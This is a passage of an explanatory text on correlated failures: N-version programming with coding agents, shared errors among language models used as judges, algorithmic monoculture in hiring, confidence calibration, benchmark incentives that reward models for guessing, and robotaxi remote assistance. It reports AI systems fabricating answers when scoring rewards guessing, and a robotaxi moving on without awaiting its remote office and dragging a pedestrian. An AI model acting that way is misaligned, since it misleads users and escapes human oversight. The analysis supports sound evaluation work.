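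Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many extra versions this would require. In one example, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and only 10% of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

Voting makes failure more likely on any input that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote of three fails on it 65% of the time, and a vote of very many fails almost always.

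One remedy is to have the teams deliberately use different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to versions built with different methods and showed that this lowers the chance of joint failure. In the example above, suppose a second method also has 2% of inputs on which half of its programs fail, but a different 2%. Then a program built with one method would never fail on the same input as a program built with the other, so joint failures would be rarer than if the programs failed independently. Measurement is needed to tell whether real methods have such separate weaknesses.

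### The experiment repeated with AI

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

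Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies, writing in different programming languages, made this mistake.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results strong evidence for voting. Across all 17,296 groups of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures in the study. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program. Another 1,000 acceptance tests would almost certainly have excluded it. Voting hardly helped against the more common problem,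 a geometry mistake that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, where that mistake dominates, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a broader study of twelve models, five programming languages and 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of that gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

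### Shared errors among language models

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

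When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when wrong, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

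Random choice is a low baseline, however, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. Two people who had never met would also agree on more than a third of their mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, all the models that know the right answer will appear to share an error. The study clearly shows that models resemble each other, but not how much of the resemblance comes from the models rather than the questions. Either way, someone who relies on agreement among several models is misled.

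A model is therefore a poor grader of similar models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, weaker models scored too high because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct, while models stronger than the grader scored too low.

The natural response is to get the second opinion from a different family of models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether claims in five datasets were true. The researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They read each model's verdict from its written answer and also with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

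With one kind of probe, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The joint failure formula shows why the benefit is so small. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%. A buyer who picks a less accurate second model for variety can easily end up worse off. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is more useful than knowing which companies made the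 models.

Measuring shared errors normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of them without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose two models face 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. The check then shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, when the real rate is 10%. It misses the four cases in which the models are wrong but consistent, so two models that never contradict themselves can pass the check and still share many errors.

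### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often use a panel of language models to grade other models' answers. If the panel has n members, whose errors all have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with each other, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m independent members would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

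m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent voters, however many members it has.

Four studies from 2026 measured failures that happen together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, *SynthAVE* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested panels of judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues) tested small models that answered questions by betting in a simulated market.

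| Panel | Members | Average correlation | Effective voters | Limit for a larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Begin and colleagues, different models | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

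Begin and colleagues confirmed the limit by experiment. When they raised the number of copies from 5 to 40, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was no more accurate than one model. They traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers teach a model to favour the kinds of answer judges prefer. In one model with 8 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

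A panel with a small effective number can still be useful. The 21 members in *SynthAVE* were worth fewer than three independent voters, but together they were more accurate than any one of them. It is dangerous, though, to treat their agreement as 21 separate confirmations. The nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If they had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item.

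Correlation figures also depend on what counts as an error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so part of the correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had made a mistake that the other could have corrected.

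### When every model is wrong

The average correlation between pairs of models can also miss what matters most to someone combining them. Suppose three systems answer four equally common questions, and systems that fail give the same wrong answer. Here are two possible groups:

| Question | Systems that fail in Group A | Systems that fail in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | First | First and second |
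| 3 | Second | First and third |
| 4 | Third | Second and third |

In both groups, every system has 50% coverage, and any two systems fail together on one question in four, so their failures are uncorrelated. But a majority vote gets three questions right in Group A and only one in Group B. Someone who always knew which system to trust would get three right in Group A and all four in Group B.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if a combined system must return one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the share of questions that every member gets wrong. This limit applies to voting, to routers that send each question to the most suitable model, and to systems that try a cheap model first, but not to systems that write a new answer from the members' attempts.

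Chen measured that share for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. Question format also matters, because on a multiple-choice test at least one of many models is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them.

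Getting close to the limit is also difficult. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained several routers, but none reliably scored higher than the best model. A language model given a summary of each model's strengths sent every question to the model that was best overall. When the best models disagree, the wording of a question seems to contain little information about which one will get it right.

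In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the highest score possible when choosing among the models' answers. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

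Manrique and colleagues are only partly right that majority voting does not help. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. A law firm that didn't know which model was best would do better to use the vote than to pick a model at random. But if the models had failed independently, the vote would have scored about 98%, so shared errors eliminated most of the possible gain. Giving the weakest models, which scored below 60%, the same vote as the strongest probably lowered the score too.

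Some shared failures were due to flaws in the test. All 15 models failed the same five questions, one of which was about a document the researchers had not supplied. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When every model fails the same question, an evaluator should check the question before drawing conclusions about the models.

### An imperfect check on a person

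Much of this evidence concerns models checking other models. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an AI system can make people safer even when it is well below the standard for working alone. The paper responds to a test of laboratory safety knowledge, whose designers considered models unsafe to use because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6% of hazards (0.20 × 0.30), while the researcher alone misses 20%. A tired researcher who notices only half of the hazards would gain even more, because the share missed would fall from 50% to 15%. Radpour's reason to expect different errors is that a language model doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift or stop noticing a danger it has seen every day for months.

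The 6% figure assumes that the researcher and the assistant miss hazards independently, but the argument holds without that assumption. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 11.5% of hazards, still far fewer than the 20% that the researcher misses alone. The assistant would add nothing only if the correlation reached about 0.76, where it would miss every hazard that the researcher misses.

A greater threat is that having the assistant may make the researcher less careful. At a correlation of 0.3, the assistant's benefit would disappear if the researcher's miss rate rose from 20% to about 44%. The assistant also helps only if the researcher acts on its warnings, which is less likely if many are false alarms.

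The assistant's errors probably differ from the researcher's more for some causes than for others. An assistant is well placed to catch a lapse, such as forgetting to ground a container, because it doesn't get tired as the researcher does. It is less likely to catch a misconception that is common in textbooks and on the internet, because it learned from the same texts. Radpour's general point, that 70% accuracy alone doesn't show whether a check is worth having, holds in both cases. The useful figure is the share of the researcher's misses that the assistant catches.

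### A thousand copies of one system

Copies of one system share every fault in their software. Consider two fleets of 1,000 driverless cars. In the first, each car breaks down on 0.1% of days, independently of the others. In the second, all the cars break down on the same 0.1% of days. Every car in both fleets works on 99.9% of days.

| | Independent breakdowns | Simultaneous breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
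| Average breakdowns per year | 365 | 365 |
| Days with no breakdowns | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than five breakdowns | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Likely number on the worst day in ten years | 6 | 1,000 |

The first fleet needs a small recovery crew that works on most days. A crew that size would be almost useless to the second fleet, which blocks streets all over the city about once every three years. The two fleets would have the same expected harm if every breakdown were equally harmful, but the thousandth stalled car in a day does more harm than the first, because tow trucks have run out and ambulances have fewer ways around.

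The second fleet is better for some purposes. A company that needs all 1,000 vehicles to do its work would have a full fleet on 99.9% of days instead of 37%. A single software update or recall may also remove the shared fault from every car.

In a large fleet, even a slight correlation between cars greatly increases the variance in the number of breakdowns per day. For n cars with correlation ρ between each pair, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the cars broke down independently. This is the same factor that reduces the effective number of voters. For 1,000 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 11 times as large. A test of one car, however long, can't reveal this correlation, because detecting it requires comparing several cars on the same day.

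For example, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets, some at intersections, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

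The cars could therefore handle a dark signal, and one car tested at one broken light might have passed. But all the cars relied on the same staff to answer their requests, and that shared resource failed. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests an hour, and 1,000 cars normally make 50. If a power cut makes each car ask twice an hour, 2,000 requests arrive an hour and the queue grows by 1,900 every hour. Human drivers faced the same dark signals but did not have to wait for answers from a shared office. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which should reduce requests.

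### People whom every employer rejects

When many organisations use the same model, or similar ones, their mistakes can fall on the same people. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. Suppose five employers each use screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, about one qualified applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If the employers use identical software and criteria, one in ten is rejected by all five. In both cases, each employer can truthfully report that its software handles 90% of qualified applicants correctly.

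Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 60 real résumés, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. Each firm used a model to rank the applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model chosen at random from the 20, about 20% got no interview, roughly the same share as if only five or six firms had ranked people at random. If every firm used the same model and got the same ranking from it, 75% would get no interview.

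Random ranking is a strange ideal, though, because 20 perfect recruiters who agreed on the best quarter of applicants would all reject the other 75%. The share of applicants whom everyone rejects therefore includes both deserved rejections and mistakes, and the harm of monoculture comes from the mistakes. Estimating how many are mistakes requires an independent judgement of who was qualified. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand and found that the models' deviations from these ratings were also strongly correlated.

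The effect on applicants as a group is disputed too. Kim and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by two of them, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Firms still fill about the same number of jobs, and people who receive several offers can choose the one they prefer. But a qualified person whom the shared model misjudges can still lose out, because applying to more firms no longer gives them another chance. No employer can identify these people from its own records, which show only its own rejections.

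## Whether failing cases can be recognised in advance

A system that handles 90% of cases is much more useful if its owner can tell which 10% it gets wrong. Suppose the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If it flags exactly those 100, people need to check only those, but if its confidence doesn't indicate where the errors are, they must check all 1,000 to find every error. Coverage is 90% in both situations, but the second requires ten times as much checking.

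### Answering only when confident

Most systems fall between these extremes. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and passes other cases on, usually to a person. This requires a confidence score for each answer. A language model's score can come from the probability it assigns to the answer, a percentage it states, or how often it repeats the answer over several attempts. The developer sets a threshold, and the system passes on every case that scores below it. The share of cases it still answers is the answer rate, which researchers usually call "coverage", although it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right.

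Suppose a system's 1,000 answers have four different scores. Each row shows the result of putting the threshold at that score:

| Confidence score | Cases with this score | Errors among them | Answer rate | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 300 | 15 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 90% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 100% | 10% |

Plotting the last two columns gives the risk-coverage curve. With a threshold of 95%, the system answers 800 cases and gets 20 wrong, while people check the other 200 and find 80 errors. If the scores carried no information, the curve would be flat at an error rate of about 10%. With perfect scores, the error rate would stay at zero until the system answered more than 90% of cases.

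The best threshold depends on costs and follows the same break-even rule as for alarms. If a check costs $2 and an undetected error costs $20, the company should check the answers with scores of 80% and 40%. For AI agents, timing also matters. A confidence rating given after the task, as in the Princeton study, can help a reviewer find doubtful work, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

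### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. It discriminates well if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system in the table is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.89.

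A system can be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Grimbly's *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but nobody can use its confidence to pick out the right answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found nearly the opposite in Microsoft-Decision-1. Its AUC was 0.81, but it was overconfident, with an average gap of 33 percentage points between its confidence and its success rate.

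Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. If a model is right on only 60% of the answers to which it assigns 95% confidence, the developer can replace 95% with 60%. This recalibration keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the AUC or the risk-coverage curve.

Grimbly measured the effect of poor discrimination in seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To stay within its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, and recalibration did not raise that share. The 7.6% figure is optimistic because Grimbly set the thresholds knowing which answers were right.

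Question difficulty may explain part of the gap in AUC between English and the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to equalise accuracy, the gap almost disappeared, because the models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers to hard English questions were correct. Most of the gap remained when the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, but the models also got more of the African-language versions wrong, so the cause is still unclear. Systems may be worst at recognising their errors on the kinds of case where they make the most.

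Good discrimination also can't make up for a lack of right answers. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and must answer a share c, at most p ÷ c of its answers can be right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applied this limit to diagnoses of rare diseases. Qwen-32B's confidence had an AUC of 0.90, but the model was right so rarely that if it answered only the 10% of cases it was surest of, at most 43% of those answers could be right. Frontier models were right in 16% to 22% of cases, so the limit didn't restrict them at that answer rate.

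Discrimination can be measured only if a system makes some errors. The rheumatology study calculated an AUC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers, so GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had no AUC on one test because they made too few mistakes. A system with 99% coverage would have to be tested on about 500 cases to make five mistakes.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A language model can decline a question by answering "I don't know", but most benchmarks give it no credit for doing so. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

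| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, because it gives two more right answers per 100 questions. But it also gives 49 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the benefit from a right one.

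*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are encouraged to make things up when scoring gives no credit for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing. Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, even though the chance of being right is only 1 in 365. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

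Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the target, t, so the model does best by answering only in that case. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.

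Kalai and colleagues attribute models' false statements partly to initial training and partly to scoring. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements after initial training is at least about twice its error rate on a balanced true-or-false test, so a model that can't recognise errors will make them. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result resembles the Good–Turing method. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline those questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores discourage this. Their argument establishes that this incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes.

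### Tests of abstention in 2026

Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive in a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models and added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and withheld its answer if they didn't. The error rates below follow from the published accuracies and net scores.

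| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30, which most users would accept. But a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out of all four models.

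The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, and the safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, they had it choose the better of the two answers instead of declining. But without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

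Newer models do much better on a test that penalises errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the company launched the benchmark in November 2025, it reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. In April 2026, it ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but third on net score, with 20 points against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both measures, with 79% right and a net score of 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

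Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, but the third lowest is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. Fable 5.2's scores imply that it was wrong on about 12% of questions and declined or only partly answered about 9%, so when it didn't get a question right, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline or answer only partly.

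Other tests give mixed results on whether reasoning improves models' self-knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions, and more reasoning effort generally improved the results. Two models did better than the human tester, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Both findings can hold, because a model may accurately report low confidence in an answer that it should have withheld. *PhantomBench* tests models on concepts that don't exist, and found that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. Testers can invent as many concepts as they like, so this may be an easy way to examine a heavy tail of rare facts.

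### What conformal prediction guarantees

A system can give a range of answers wide enough to contain the correct one as often as promised, instead of declining hard cases. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the width. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version for a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

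Suppose the doctor has a prediction model and results from 99 patients whose data was not used to build it. The doctor calculates how far off the model was for each patient and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, the doctor takes the 90th error, say 8 mmHg, and gives each new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 8. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, since a worse model produces wider ranges, but new patients must come from the same population as the earlier ones.

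But the 90% is an average over all patients. If the range is right for 98% of one group of 500 patients and only 50% of another group of 100, it is still right for exactly 90% of the 600 overall. In Barber and colleagues' example, a 95% guarantee could hold even if the doctor were wrong about every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough about older patients to keep the average at 95%.

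Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like themselves. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average. With continuous measurements such as age and weight, no earlier patient matches a new one exactly, and the drug might work quite differently for the new patient. If researchers can assume that similar patients respond similarly, they can approach this guarantee as they collect more data.

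Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right at least 95% of the time in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A doctor can meet it by using ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it (0.5% ÷ 10%). These ranges may be too wide to be useful, but the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

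Guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. In Mondrian conformal prediction, the doctor repeats the procedure separately within each group, such as patients under and over 25. This works exactly, but only if the groups don't overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) introduced a method that also handles overlapping groups, such as women and people under 25. According to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), a version with added randomness achieves the promised rate exactly in every listed group, though it can take more computation than simpler methods.

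Each group still needs its own data. If a group has fewer than nine earlier patients, applying the procedure to that group separately can't give a finite 90% range. And if nobody thinks to list the group for which the model works badly, the doctor may never learn that the group's coverage rate is 50%.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis use a form of selective prediction. When a car can't proceed, or its software has low confidence about how to, it sends a request for help to a person in a remote office. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. Koopman calls today's services a hybrid of computer and human driver, and sets four conditions for the arrangement to be safe.

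A self-driving car that relies on remote assistants must detect when it needs their help. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers this problem far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations missing from its training. Koopman cites a Cruise robotaxi that had a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car alerted its remote office but started to pull over without waiting for a reply, and dragged the pedestrian.

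The remote assistant must also understand the situation. A live picture may not be enough, since the explanation could be a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.

Remote assistants need enough time and control to resolve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds, and a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 200 metres in ten seconds. Remote advice is therefore useful mainly to a car that has stopped or can safely stop. Connection delays are much shorter. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies, found average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. It criticises Waymo for a delay of 250 milliseconds to its overseas staff, compared with 150 milliseconds to its staff in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter when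 a car is moving, but matters little once it has stopped.

Companies must train and monitor assistants to keep their mistakes rare, because the car may be unable to correct them. If an assistant gives the wrong answer about whether a traffic light is red, the car has no better source to check.

### Whether remote help counts as handling

All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars can drive safely without remote assistance and would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo describes remote assistance as "advice, not control" and says its software can reject a suggestion. Tesla is a partial exception because its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. This incident disproves the claim that the cars always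 reject bad advice, though it can't show how often they accept it. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman strongly disagrees with the idea that these assistants have no role in safety.

Whether to count a scenario as handled when a remote assistant resolves it depends on what the figure is for. Suppose a self-driving fleet meets 1,000 unusual situations. The cars resolve 900 alone and ask for help with 80, of which 76 end safely. In the other 20, they fail without asking. Passengers and other road users care about the combined result, which is 97.6%. An investor who wants to know how many staff a larger fleet would need should look at the 80 requests, and an engineer measuring the software alone should use 90%. Even perfect assistants would raise the combined figure only to 98%, because the cars don't ask for help with the other 20.

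Outsiders can't calculate these figures for real fleets, since all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) does report that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, so staff can't have been guiding the cars for most of each journey, but they could have answered a brief request on every ride.

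If a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the French transport ministry's *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024) requires its developer to include that intervention in the safety demonstration. This avoids having to decide whether the system or the remote operator deserves the credit. The developer would have to show that help arrives in time even when many cars request it at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

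## Near-perfect scores on language model benchmarks

When two models both score close to 100%, very few questions separate them. On a test of 500 questions, a model that scores 98% gets ten wrong and one that scores 99% gets five. That difference of five questions could come from a real difference in ability, from luck, or from mistakes in the answer key.

A percentage point also means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes only one failure in 50. Converting a score p to log-odds shows the difference:

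Log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

| Change in score | Failures removed | Change in log-odds | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 2% | 0.04 | 19,000 |
| 90% to 95% | 50% | 0.75 | 210 |
| 98% to 99% | 50% | 0.70 | 1,100 |
| 99.8% to 99.9% | 50% | 0.69 | 11,500 |

The last column gives the number of questions needed for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, if each model answers its own random sample. A one-point gap is easier to detect near 100% than near 50%, because scores vary less there. But when failures are ten times rarer, a tester needs about ten times as many questions to show that one model fails half as often as another. A test of 500 questions is enough to show this at 90% but not at 98%.

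Log-odds don't show whether halving the failures matters. Going from 98% to 99% prevents one failure a month for a company with 100 monthly requests, and 10,000 for a company with a million.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

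Their saturation index compares the highest score, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the gap

Standard error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ N)

Index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it approaches zero as the gap between their scores grows. For a benchmark with n items, N is the square root of n, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

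The index covers only the first half of the definition, since it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, whatever that score is. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, but it still falls in their highest saturation category. Their result therefore doesn't mean that models have near-perfect scores on half of all benchmarks.

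### How the item count changes the result

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 93%. If N is 100, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, R is 0.60 and the index is about 0.70, just enough to count as high saturation. If N is 10,000, the standard error is 0.34 points, R is 6.0 and the index is practically zero. Depending on N, the same two scores can mean that a benchmark is highly saturated or that it separates the models very clearly.

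Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With full counts, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. But the full count is the right one for judging whether the two-point gap is luck. The resulting standard error is even a little conservative, because the formula treats the models as if they had answered different questions. If all 500 of the better model's mistakes were also among the other model's 700, the standard error would be only 0.14 points.

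The smaller count could serve as a rough allowance for errors that don't shrink as a test gets longer, such as an unlucky choice of prompt or a flawed scoring rule. However, nobody derived the square root from measurements of those errors. An evaluator can check for them by rerunning the test with other prompts and scoring rules to see how much the scores change.

Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures for five benchmarks, which is enough to recalculate the index with full counts:

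| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index, default | R, full count | Index, full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
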